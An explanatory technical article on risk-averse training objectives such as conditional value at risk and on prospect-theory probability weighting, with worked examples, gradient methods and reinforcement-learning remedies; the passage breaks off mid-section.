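# Conditional value at risk, other risk-averse training objectives and prospect-theory weighting: how they work and when to use each

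## What does it mean to train on something other than the average?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to improve a score, and the score is nearly always an average. For a classifier, each training example has a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake, and training lowers the mean loss. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, and training raises its mean total reward per run. Risk-averse objectives and objectives modelled on prospect theory start from the same losses and rewards but change how much each outcome counts.

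A model's outcome distribution is the spread of losses or rewards it produces, and the mean is one of many ways to summarise it. In *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of the alternatives, Holland and Tanabe (2021) describe the choice of summary as a design decision that most of the field makes without noticing. The mean is intuitive and easy to analyse and compute, but they see little reason to use it beyond convenience and precedent. Training on the mean is called risk-neutral because a ten-point gain on one example exactly cancels a ten-point loss on another.

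The usual complaint about training on the average is that good results can cancel out bad ones. Almost everything a language model writes is harmless, so an average can miss damage that shows up only in the tail, as *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to safety methods that cap the expected harmfulness of a model's output, since good scores on benign text can offset bad scores on toxic text. A second reason to leave the average is uneven service. Holland and Tanabe note that the model with the best average can do badly by under-represented groups, even when the data contain no demographic fields. A third reason, which has little to do with safety, is that people don't judge gambles by their averages, and a designer may want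 a system that values risk as its users do. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2022) adopts cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model of human choice, because experiments show that it captures human attitudes to risk.

These motives lead to two families of objectives. Risk-averse objectives, of which conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the best known, put more weight on the worst outcomes. Probability-weighted losses modelled on prospect theory put more weight on rare extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Extra weight on the worst outcomes is clearly useful to someone worried about toxic text or badly served patients, but it is much less clear why they would want extra weight on the best ones.

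### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

An agent has three options. Steady gives a reward of 10 for certain. Fragile gives 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Long shot gives 8 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.01. Higher rewards and lower losses are better. The tail fraction α is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that an objective covers, so a smaller α is more risk-averse.

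The cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ gives the probability of a reward of $z$ or less. For Fragile it is 0 below −20, jumps to 0.05 at −20, stays flat until 12 and there jumps to 1. A quantile reads the same function backwards: the 0.10 quantile is the smallest reward at which $F$ has reached 0.10. (The median is the 0.5 quantile.) Value at risk (VaR) is simply the quantile at the tail fraction, the threshold that separates the worst α share of outcomes from the rest:

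$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : F(z)\ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR is the average of everything in that worst share. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it as an average of the quantiles from 0 up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Computing CVaR by hand means sorting the outcomes from worst to best and averaging the worst α share. At α = 1 that share includes every outcome, so CVaR is the plain average. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome. It is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or superquantile, depending on the literature.

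| Option | Average | VaR at α = 0.10 | CVaR at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fragile | 10.4 | 12 | −4 |
| Long shot | 9.92 | 8 | 8 |

Fragile's CVaR is the only entry that takes any work. Its worst tenth contains all of the −20 outcomes, which fill 5%, plus another 5% from the pile of 12s:

$$\frac{0.05\times(-20)+0.05\times 12}{0.10}=-4$$

A trainer who ranks by the average chooses Fragile, and one who ranks by CVaR chooses Steady. Long shot ranks last by the average and second by CVaR, but prospect weighting puts it first by giving the 1% chance of 200 a weight above 1%.

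The ranking depends on α. For any α of at least 0.05, Fragile's CVaR is $12-1.6/\alpha$, which exceeds Steady's 10 only when α is above 0.8. Anyone who cares about the worst half of outcomes, or even the worst three quarters, therefore prefers Steady. Below α = 0.4, Fragile also falls behind Long shot. Long shot never ranks ahead of Steady, because its CVaR starts at 8 and rises only to its average of 9.92 as α increases.

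The VaR column puts Fragile first by a wider margin than the average does. The bad outcome has probability 0.05, the threshold is 0.10, and VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. If the −20 were −2,000, Fragile's VaR would still be 12, but its CVaR would fall to −994. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) give the financial example of "naked" option positions, which carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss that VaR can miss. They also see an advantage in ignoring the far tail. When the tail is poorly modelled, a measure that ignores it is statistically steadier, and CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data. CVaR is therefore worth using if the extreme outcomes in the data are roughly right, which they may not be.

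Many papers define CVaR more briefly as the mean of the outcomes at or below VaR, $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$, but this form can fail when a single value has positive probability. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) uses it and assumes a continuous distribution, where no single value does, so it agrees with the integral. All of Fragile's probability sits on single values. Its VaR at α = 0.10 is 12 and every outcome is 12 or less, so the short form returns 10.4, the plain average, with no risk aversion. Sarykalin and colleagues explain the fix, which is to count only as much of the probability at VaR as fits in the tail, as the calculation above did with the 12s. The difference hardly matters with finely graded losses, but it matters a good deal with pass/fail rewards, where half the sample may tie at the threshold.

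### A different target makes a different answer correct

For a model that predicts probabilities, a tail objective can change which forecast is best, as well as giving hard cases more weight. Under the average of an ordinary loss such as log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened), the best forecast is the true probability, so the model should predict 80% for an outcome that has an 80% chance.

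Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove that the honest forecast is no longer the best one when only the part of the loss above a threshold counts, provided the honest forecast would put the loss above the threshold for some outcomes but not all. In their example, the true chances are 80% and 20%, the threshold is a loss of 0.5, and the best forecast is about 61% and 39%.

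The honest forecast has a loss of 0.22 when the likely outcome occurs and 1.61 when the unlikely one does. Losses under 0.5 don't count towards the training objective, so the forecaster can lower the likely outcome's probability until its loss reaches 0.5 and give that probability to the unlikely outcome, whose loss falls to 0.93. This raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.59. The tail-trained forecast protects better against a bad surprise but states the odds less accurately, so anyone who reads its outputs as probabilities will misread them.

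### Signs and levels

Much of the literature works with losses, which reverses the signs but doesn't change the substance. The worst outcomes are then the largest numbers, VaR is the point that only an α share of losses exceeds, and CVaR is the mean of the losses above VaR. The goal of training is to lower CVaR. Written as losses, Fragile's outcomes are −12 and 20, and its CVaR at α = 0.10 is +4.

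The level causes more confusion than the sign. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for one minus the tail share, so their α = 0.95 means a tail share of 0.05. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) does the same with a risk level β "close to 1". *Return Capping* (2025) calls its α a confidence level, as the finance authors do, but uses it for the tail share. The quickest check is the fraction in front of the formula, since $1/\alpha$ goes with the tail share and $1/(1-\alpha)$ with its complement. Even the tutorial by Sarykalin and colleagues, which defines everything for losses with α near 1, mistakenly prints an integral from 0 to α. On those definitions, the integral would average the mild losses and leave out the severe ones.

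### The worst 5% of what?

A tail fraction is meaningful only once the outcomes are defined. In supervised learning, the simplest choice is to pool every loss on every example into one distribution and average the largest 5%. With N examples and a tail fraction α, the objective is the mean of the αN largest losses, with αN rounded up to a whole number. Löhr and colleagues choose this version because in medicine or driving they want large errors to be rare in the population as a whole, wherever the errors come from.

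The alternative is to find the tail separately for each case and then average over cases. For a patient, the tail would be the worst 5% of what could happen to that one person, which is hard to estimate because the data usually record only one outcome per patient. This is easier with a language model, which can answer the same prompt many times. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample several responses to each prompt, apply CVaR to that prompt's rewards and average the results over prompts. However, averaging over prompts again lets good results on some prompts partly offset bad results on others. Löhr and colleagues point out that, in the same way, small errors on most patients can hide large errors on a few.

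A third arrangement reverses the order. It averages within each case or group first and then looks for the worst cases or groups.

Fragile's numbers show how far these can diverge. Suppose two language models both earn 12 on 95% of responses and −20 on the other 5%. One, call it Concentrated, fails on every response to five prompts in a hundred and never on the others. The other, Scattered, fails on 5% of the responses to every prompt. At α = 0.05 the three readings of "the worst 5%" give:

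| Tail over | Concentrated | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| All responses pooled | −20 | −20 |
| Responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 10.4 | −20 |
| Prompts, ranked by their average response | −20 | 10.4 |

Both models have the same average, 10.4, and pooling does not distinguish them. The per-prompt tail gives Concentrated a score equal to its plain average, even though five prompts get only failures. Ranking prompts by their averages misses the 5% risk that every user runs with Scattered, because no prompt's average stands out.

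In work on language models, it isn't always clear whether CVaR is computed separately for each prompt or across a batch of prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues as a per-prompt CVaR, but the algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues set out draws a batch of prompts, generates a completion for each, and keeps the lowest-scoring completions in the whole batch. Most of those will come from prompts that invite toxic text, which fits the stated aim of concentrating training on hazardous prompts. Two papers can therefore both report "CVaR at α = 0.1" for a chatbot when one measures the worst completions for each prompt and the other measures the worst completions across all prompts.

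When the units are groups of people, the treatment of the tail is a matter of fairness. If α is no larger than the worst-off group's share of the population, the objective is that group's average loss. This is a weak demand, because a group can have an acceptable average and still contain individuals whom the model treats very badly. Holland and Tanabe discuss a related condition, that every group's average loss should equal the overall average, and contrast it with the much stricter requirement that the whole loss distribution be the same for everyone.

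In reinforcement learning the unit is normally a whole episode, so the worst 5% are the episodes with the lowest total reward. Luo and Delage stress that optimising the CVaR of total reward does not break down into optimising a CVaR at each step. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of losing 10 points. The worst 10% of outcomes at each step average −10, and the two steps add up to −20. But both steps go wrong in only 1% of episodes, and exactly one goes wrong in 18%, so the worst 10% of episodes average −11. An agent scored on the sum of the per-step CVaRs would plan as if both steps went wrong in 10% of episodes.

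## How is a model trained on its worst outcomes?

Gradient training suits averages because each example contributes to an average separately. A trainer can draw 64 examples at random and average the gradients of their losses to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. CVaR can't be split up this way, because whether an example belongs to the worst 5% depends on the losses of all the other examples, and any change to the model can reorder them.

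### Replacing the sort with a search

Rockafellar and Uryasev got round this in 2000 with a formula that replaces the sort with a search over one extra number, η (eta). For a reward $Z$ it reads:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

The notation $(x)_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which the outcome $Z$ falls short of $\eta$, or 0 if it doesn't.

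To find the best η, raise it by a tiny amount δ. The first term grows by δ. Every outcome already below η now falls short by δ more, so the penalty grows by δ times the share of outcomes below η, divided by α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

$$1-\frac{P(Z<\eta)}{\alpha}$$

This slope is positive while less than an α share of outcomes lies below η and negative once more than an α share does, so the maximum is at VaR, the point that separates the worst α share from the rest. At that point, if no outcomes tie, the penalty term equals the average amount by which the worst α share falls short of VaR. Subtracting this from VaR gives the average of those outcomes, which is CVaR.

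Ties need no special treatment, because an outcome exactly at η has zero shortfall. Fragile, the option that pays 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, shows this at α = 0.10. The expression equals −20 at η = −20, −10 at η = 0, −4 at η = 12 and −13 at η = 13. The maximum is −4, the CVaR that the previous section found by splitting the pile of 12s. (At α = 0.05 the expression is −20 for every η between −20 and 12, so the best η need not be unique. VaR is the smallest of them.)

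The expression inside the braces is an average over single outcomes, so for any given η, each example's contribution depends only on its own reward. A minibatch therefore gives an unbiased gradient again. The trainer optimizes η together with the model's parameters.

For losses the signs flip, and training minimises over both η and the model:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

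Sarykalin and colleagues attribute the formula's popularity in finance to its convexity. If each loss is convex in the decision variables (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum that isn't also a global one), the whole expression is convex in those variables and η jointly, and for linear losses it becomes a linear programme. VaR lacks this property, which Prashanth and Fu (2018) give in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* as the reason it is hard to optimise. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so training them with this formula doesn't guarantee finding the best solution, though the gradients are still convenient.

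A trainer can also use CVaR as a constraint, keeping the average as the objective and requiring CVaR to stay above some floor. This may be more natural when the designer knows how bad the worst outcomes are allowed to be on average.

### One step on a minibatch

For a classifier with a batch of 64 examples and α = 0.05, the sorting version of a training step computes the 64 losses and ranks them. Since 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, the three largest losses count in full and the fourth largest is multiplied by 0.2. The trainer adds up these four values, divides by 3.2, computes the gradient of the result and updates the model. The other 60 examples have no effect on that step.

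The gradient is the weighted average of the tail examples' gradients. The threshold η shifts whenever the model changes, but this adds no term to the gradient because the objective's slope with respect to η is zero at the best η. Hong and Liu proved in 2009 that the CVaR gradient can be written as a conditional expectation, and *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) builds on that result.

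The alternative is to store η between steps and learn it. Suppose five of the 64 losses exceed the current η. That is 7.8% of the batch, above the 5% target, so the slope for η is 1 − 0.078/0.05 = −0.56. Because training minimises the objective, η moves up. If only two losses exceed η, the slope is +0.375 and η moves down. It settles where about 5% of losses exceed it. In the same step, the model's parameters receive the gradients of the losses above η, each scaled by 1/α.

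The two versions differ most when batches are small. Sorting within a batch understates the tail loss on average, because it picks the best η for that batch rather than for the whole distribution. With one example per batch, the worst 5% of the batch is that example, and the procedure becomes ordinary training on the average. With ten examples, it keeps only the worst, which sits on average at about the 9th percentile, whereas outcomes in the true worst 5% sit on average at the 2.5th. A stored η avoids this bias because it accumulates information over many batches, but it can lag. If the model improves quickly and no loss exceeds η any more, the model gets no gradient until η has come down.

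When each prompt has its own tail, a single stored threshold η isn't enough, because hard and easy prompts need different ones. Liu and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict η from the prompt and α. They prefer this to sorting samples to find the tail, partly because the errors of that method are hard to analyse. They prove that their version converges to a stationary point, though not necessarily the best one.

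### When the model's choices decide what happens

In supervised learning, the data stay fixed while the model changes, but a reinforcement-learning agent's parameters also affect which outcomes occur, and the reward itself usually can't be differentiated. Policy-gradient methods therefore sample episodes by running the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), then make the sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed.

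The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula extends this to CVaR almost at once. For a fixed η, maximising it means maximising the average of $-(\eta-R)_+/\alpha$, where $R$ is an episode's total reward. That is an ordinary average of an ordinary, if unusual, reward. Applying the usual policy gradient and setting η to VaR gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\}\,(R-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

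Tamar and colleagues reached the same formula by differentiating the tail average directly. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 otherwise. The last factor, summed over the episode's actions, is the direction in parameter space that makes those actions more likely. If VaR is 8, an episode with a return of 5 gets a weight of −3, one with a return of 1 gets −7, and any with a return of 8 or more gets 0. Because no weight is ever positive, the agent learns only by making the actions in its worst episodes less likely, and good actions gain probability only as a side effect.

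In the ordinary policy gradient, a trainer may subtract any constant from the reward, since the constant cancels out on average. When training on only the worst α share of episodes, the constant has to be VaR. Without the subtraction, the episode that earned 5 would get a weight of +5, and training would make one of the worst episodes more likely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from using the ordinary policy gradient on the worst α share can be arbitrarily large and doesn't vanish with more data.

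Their algorithm runs N episodes, sorts them by total reward, uses the reward at position αN (rounded up) as the estimate of VaR, and applies the formula. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of N. They tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05, 1,000 games per update and extra points for clearing several lines at once. Compared with a player trained by ordinary policy gradient, the CVaR-trained player scored lower on average but higher in its worst 5% of games. It also learned to avoid deep wells, the narrow gaps that earn many points when the right piece arrives but otherwise push the stack towards the top.

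This estimator uses only a few of the episodes in each batch. The episode that sets the threshold has weight zero, since its reward minus VaR is zero. In a batch of 64 at α = 0.05, the fourth-worst episode sets the threshold, so only the three worse ones contribute to the gradient. With 20 episodes or fewer, the worst episode is itself the threshold, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero whatever the rewards were. Likewise, if the tail is computed separately for each prompt from eight sampled responses, the gradient is zero unless α is above 1/8.

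Tamar and colleagues recommend importance sampling for small α, which means generating bad episodes on purpose and down-weighting them to correct for the oversampling. Their Tetris test used α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, so the tail held two games. Importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence in that test.

### Ties in the tail, and pass/fail rewards

The method can also stop learning, and more data does not fix this. If every episode in the tail earned the same reward, that reward is also the VaR, so every weight is zero. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a flat stretch of bad outcomes a tail barrier and the resulting stagnation "blindness to success".

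They prove how unlikely training is to escape once the gradient is zero. Suppose a quarter of a policy's episodes tie for the lowest return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes. About 100 episodes in a batch will tie, and the gradient stays at zero unless fewer than 20 do. The chance of fewer than 20 ties occurring even once in a million training steps is below one in ten million. A larger batch lowers that chance further, because the share of ties varies less between batches.

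(Supervised training mostly escapes this. There the tail examples contribute the gradients of their own losses, with no factor of loss minus VaR, so three examples with equal losses still give the model something to learn from.)

The pure case of a tie is a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which is how trainers often score code that must pass tests or answers that a program can check. Let $f$ be the failure rate. If $f$ is at least α, the worst α share consists entirely of failures and CVaR is 0. If $f$ is smaller, the tail holds all the failures plus enough passes to fill it, and its average is $(\alpha-f)/\alpha$. Together:

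$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{f}{\alpha}\Big)$$

At α = 0.05, a model that fails 30% of the time and one that fails 6% of the time both score 0. The gradient is zero in both cases, so training doesn't push the first towards the second. When the failure rate $f$ is below 5%, the score is linear in $f$ and its gradient is 20 times that of the average pass rate. This is the same direction as in risk-neutral training, so pass/fail CVaR never adds risk aversion.

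Applying conditional value at risk to each prompt separately is counterproductive when rewards are pass/fail. The objective is flat on every prompt that the model fails more often than α. With α = 0.05, training would ignore the hard prompts and improve only those the model already passes at least 95% of the time, which is nearly the opposite of what a worst-case objective is for. Ranking prompts by pass rate and training on the worst ones avoids most of this problem, because pass rates can take intermediate values even when each reward is only pass or fail.

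Tamar and colleagues' theory assumed continuous rewards, so they suggested adding a little random noise to discrete ones. They thought the issue mattered little in practice, and their discrete Tetris scores caused no trouble. But a Tetris score can take many values, and they started from a policy that ordinary training had already improved. With pass/fail rewards, if the noise is uniform between 0 and ε on failures and the failure rate $f$ exceeds α, CVaR becomes $\varepsilon\alpha/2f$. This rises as failures become rarer, so the gradient points the right way, but its size is proportional to ε and is therefore negligible when the noise is, unless the optimiser rescales it.

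### Getting the signal back

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a maze with two routes to a target worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points that averages 32. The long route avoids the zone, which gives it a better CVaR at α = 0.05 but a worse average than the short route. Under plain CVaR policy gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these was ever in the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes were all tied at −32 because the agent had wandered without reaching the guard or the target.

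The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. First, the tail fraction starts at 1 (risk-neutral training) and shrinks steadily to the target over the first 80% of training, so that successful episodes count early on. Second, a sampler learns which conditions produce bad outcomes (here, a guard who is present and expensive) and generates more of them. With only the shrinking tail fraction, the agent learned the short route, as it would under risk-neutral training. With only the sampler, it still failed to learn from successful episodes. With both, it found the long route.

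In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, where the agent had to follow an erratic leading car, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Plain CVaR training produced a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training did. CeSoR's sampler requires some control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator or when choosing prompts, but not with a fixed stream of real-world experience.

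*Return Capping* needs no such control. It keeps every episode, rather than discarding the good ones, and reduces any total reward above a cap $C$ to $C$. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped reward also maximises CVaR. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the shortfall $(C-R)_+$ equals $C-\min(R,C)$, so with the threshold fixed at $C$, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average of $\min(R,C)$.

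For a fixed threshold, then, capping and discarding have the same gradient on average, but capping gives the trainer more options. The trainer can subtract an ordinary baseline, such as the average capped reward, so that a good episode gets a positive weight instead of zero. The trainer can also set the cap above the current policy's VaR, so that a success still scores higher than the failures when many failures have the same reward. Finally, the capped total can be split into rewards for single steps, which lets training credit individual actions instead of the whole episode. With a cap of 10, an agent that collects 6, 3 and 5 has capped running totals of 6, 9 and 10, so its adjusted rewards are 6, 3 and 1. For pooled pass/fail rewards, any useful cap still ranks passes above failures, so training is the same as ordinary training on the average reward.

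Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap a little towards the current policy's VaR after each update and keeps it at or above a minimum. The CVaR of any known policy, such as one that does nothing, is a safe minimum.

Mead and colleagues also built a stronger baseline, which applies PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update) to the worst α share of episodes. They made the guarded maze harder by removing the limit of 32 on step penalties, and trained each method from six random starting points at α = 0.05:

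| Method | Runs that learned the long, safe route | Runs that learned the short, risky route | Runs that never learned to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each of six bets, plain CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.2 learned to bet nothing, while return capping found a policy whose worst outcomes were clearly better. On a route-planning task, the PPO baseline matched return capping in six of eight runs, but PPO never reached the goal in the other two. These are small simulated tasks with few runs each.

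The minimum cap mattered more than the theory suggests. In both mazes, when the minimum was set at the theoretically correct value, the agent settled on the short route and stopped exploring. A lower minimum worked better. The do-nothing minimum did not work reliably on a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing simulation, so Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn.

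Other remedies reuse the discarded episodes in different ways. Luo and Delage describe a 2024 method by Kim and Min that learns to predict the probability that the current episode will end in the tail, and scales each step's reward by that probability. In the same year, Luo and other colleagues published a method that mixes a fixed risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. It works best where cautious and average-maximising behaviour are mostly the same. The two conflict in Mead and colleagues' Lunar Lander, and there the method fell back to the risk-neutral policy.

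Luo and Delage's 2026 method uses the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles from 0 to α. They train on a weighted sum of CVaR in its usual form and this average. The two are equal, so the objective stays the same, but the quantile form lets the agent learn from every step of every episode, including successful ones. The agent keeps an estimate of each quantile of its future reward in each state. After a step, it compares the outcome with its estimate for level β, then raises the estimate by an amount proportional to β if the outcome was at least as high, or lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − β if not. Luo and Delage report that this substantially improves on plain CVaR policy gradient and consistently beats the other methods they tried, in environments where it is easy to check whether the agent is behaving cautiously.

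### Decisions in sequence

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the average of the next reward plus the value of the next state. This lets an agent choose well using only its current state. The equation works because an average of averages is again an average. The CVaR of a total reward has no such equation over ordinary states, because the right choice can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

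Suppose the threshold η is 10 and one decision remains, between a certain 2 points and a coin flip for 0 or 6. The best choice is the one with the smaller expected shortfall below 10:

| Points so far | Shortfall with the certain 2 | Average shortfall with the coin flip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Coin flip |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | Certain 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The agent with 8 points plays safe. The agent with 10 can no longer lose anything that affects CVaR. The agent with 4 gambles, because below the threshold a point gained exactly offsets a point lost. An agent trained on CVaR is averse to the risk of falling into the tail, but it is risk-neutral when all the possible outcomes are in the tail.

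Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that it is enough to add the reward so far to the state. For a fixed η, the agent receives only a penalty of $(\eta-R)_+$, at the end of the episode, and an ordinary Bellman equation holds for the enlarged state. An outer search finds η. Luo and Delage note that learning is slow because all the feedback arrives at the end. Return capping eases this by giving rewards at each step, but it also requires the running total. Many practitioners leave the total out and accept a policy that reacts only to the current state. Tamar and colleagues did so in Tetris and still got sensible play.

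Another way to recover a Bellman equation is to change the objective. Nested (or dynamic) CVaR replaces the average in the equation with a CVaR at every step, so each state's value is the CVaR of the sum of the next reward and the next state's value. The version used so far, static CVaR, is the CVaR of the whole episode's total reward. In the earlier two-step example, static CVaR is −11 and nested CVaR is −20, because nested CVaR is calculated as if both steps go wrong.

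Nested CVaR is often the more cautious of the two for this reason, but not always. Suppose α is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent down one of two roads. Road A has a 20% chance of losing 10 points, and road B has an 80% chance of losing 5. The worst half of all episodes averages −6. Nested CVaR first averages the worst half on each road, which gives −4 for A and −5 for B, and then takes the worse road, so its result is −5. It is milder here because it averages the worst 50% of episodes on each road, whereas the true worst half contains 20% of the episodes on A and 80% of those on B. *Return Capping* likewise cites earlier work for the claim that nested CVaR can lead to behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic.

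In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole spread of future rewards. Much of the work that combines this method with CVaR optimises the nested version, so an agent trained that way at α = 0.05 may not achieve the highest possible average return over its worst 5% of episodes.

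## How do probability-weighted losses based on prospect theory work?

Objectives based on prospect theory reweight every outcome, whereas CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside its tail. The weights come from experiments on how people choose between gambles, and machine-learning researchers later used them in training objectives.

### The three parts of cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted their model to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure sums of money. In cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a reference point $x_0$ divides outcomes into gains and losses. A value function then turns each gain or loss into felt value:

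$$v(x)=\begin{cases}(x-x_0)^{0.88} & x\ge x_0\\ -2.25\,(x_0-x)^{0.88} & x<x_0\end{cases}$$

The exponent flattens the curve slightly, so a gain ten times as large feels about 7.6 times as good. The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both numbers are medians over the participants. The median participant wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100.

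The third part is the weighting function $w$, which replaces probabilities with decision weights:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where a γ of 1 would leave probabilities unchanged. The prices people put on gambles show this distortion. The median participant valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff, and a 99% chance of $200 at $188, less than its average payoff of $198.

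Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, gives axioms for another curve, $w(p)=\exp(-(-\ln p)^{c})$ with $c$ between 0 and 1. It crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 37%, whatever the value of $c$, so it overweights probabilities below that point and underweights those above it. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to experimental data, and the best one used this curve with a power value function.

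| True probability | 1992 curve, gains | 1992 curve, losses | Prelec, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.022% | 0.007% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

The two formulas give nearly the same weight to a 1% chance of a gain, but for a one-in-a-million chance their weights differ by a factor of more than eight. We can't tell from the 1992 experiment which is right, because it included no probability below 1%. Tversky and Kahneman call their fit reasonably good between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Anyone who trains on a weighting function is therefore extrapolating at very small probabilities, the part of the curve that distinguishes it from a plain average.

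Cumulative prospect theory applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities. A gain's decision weight is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing strictly better. A loss's weight is calculated the same way from the worst outcome, using the chances of doing at least that badly and strictly worse. The original prospect theory of 1979 transformed each outcome's probability separately, which can give too much total weight to a large number of unlikely outcomes. For example, if ten slightly different prizes of about 200, each with a 0.1% chance, replace a single prize of 200 with a 1% chance, separate weighting gives each of the ten a weight of 1.4%, or 14% in total, compared with 5.5% for the single prize. Cumulative weighting gives the ten prizes 5.5% in total. Training needs the cumulative version because almost every loss in a dataset is a distinct value with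 the same tiny probability, so separate weighting would give them all the same weight.

### The three options again

The opening section compared Steady (10 for certain), Fragile (12 with probability 0.95, otherwise −20) and Long shot (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 200). With the reference point at 0 and the weighting function alone, Fragile is worth

$$0.793\times 12-0.111\times 20\approx 7.3$$

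and Long shot is worth

$$0.055\times 200+0.945\times 8\approx 18.6$$

| Option | Average | Value function alone | Weighting alone | Both | Certain reward that feels as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Fragile | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Long shot | 9.92 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 16.4 |

Long shot has the lowest average of the three, but the weighting function makes it worth as much as a guaranteed 16.4 under the full theory. With the value function alone, Steady ranks first, as it does under CVaR at α = 0.10.

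The reference point also affects the decision weights. Fragile's bad outcome has a weight of 11% when it counts as a loss. If the reference point moves down to −20, the same outcome becomes the smallest gain, and its weight becomes 21%, which is 100% minus the weight of the 12s. Decision weights for a mixture of gains and losses need not add up to 100%, and Fragile's add up to about 90% when its bad outcome is a loss. Adding the same constant to every reward can change the ranking under CPT, but never under CVaR, which has no reference point.

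### Reweighting a batch of losses

In 2019 Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar, in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, brought the weighting function into supervised learning. They left out the reference point and the value function in order to study the weighting by itself. Their objective, which they call human risk, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\; w'(F(\ell))\big]$$

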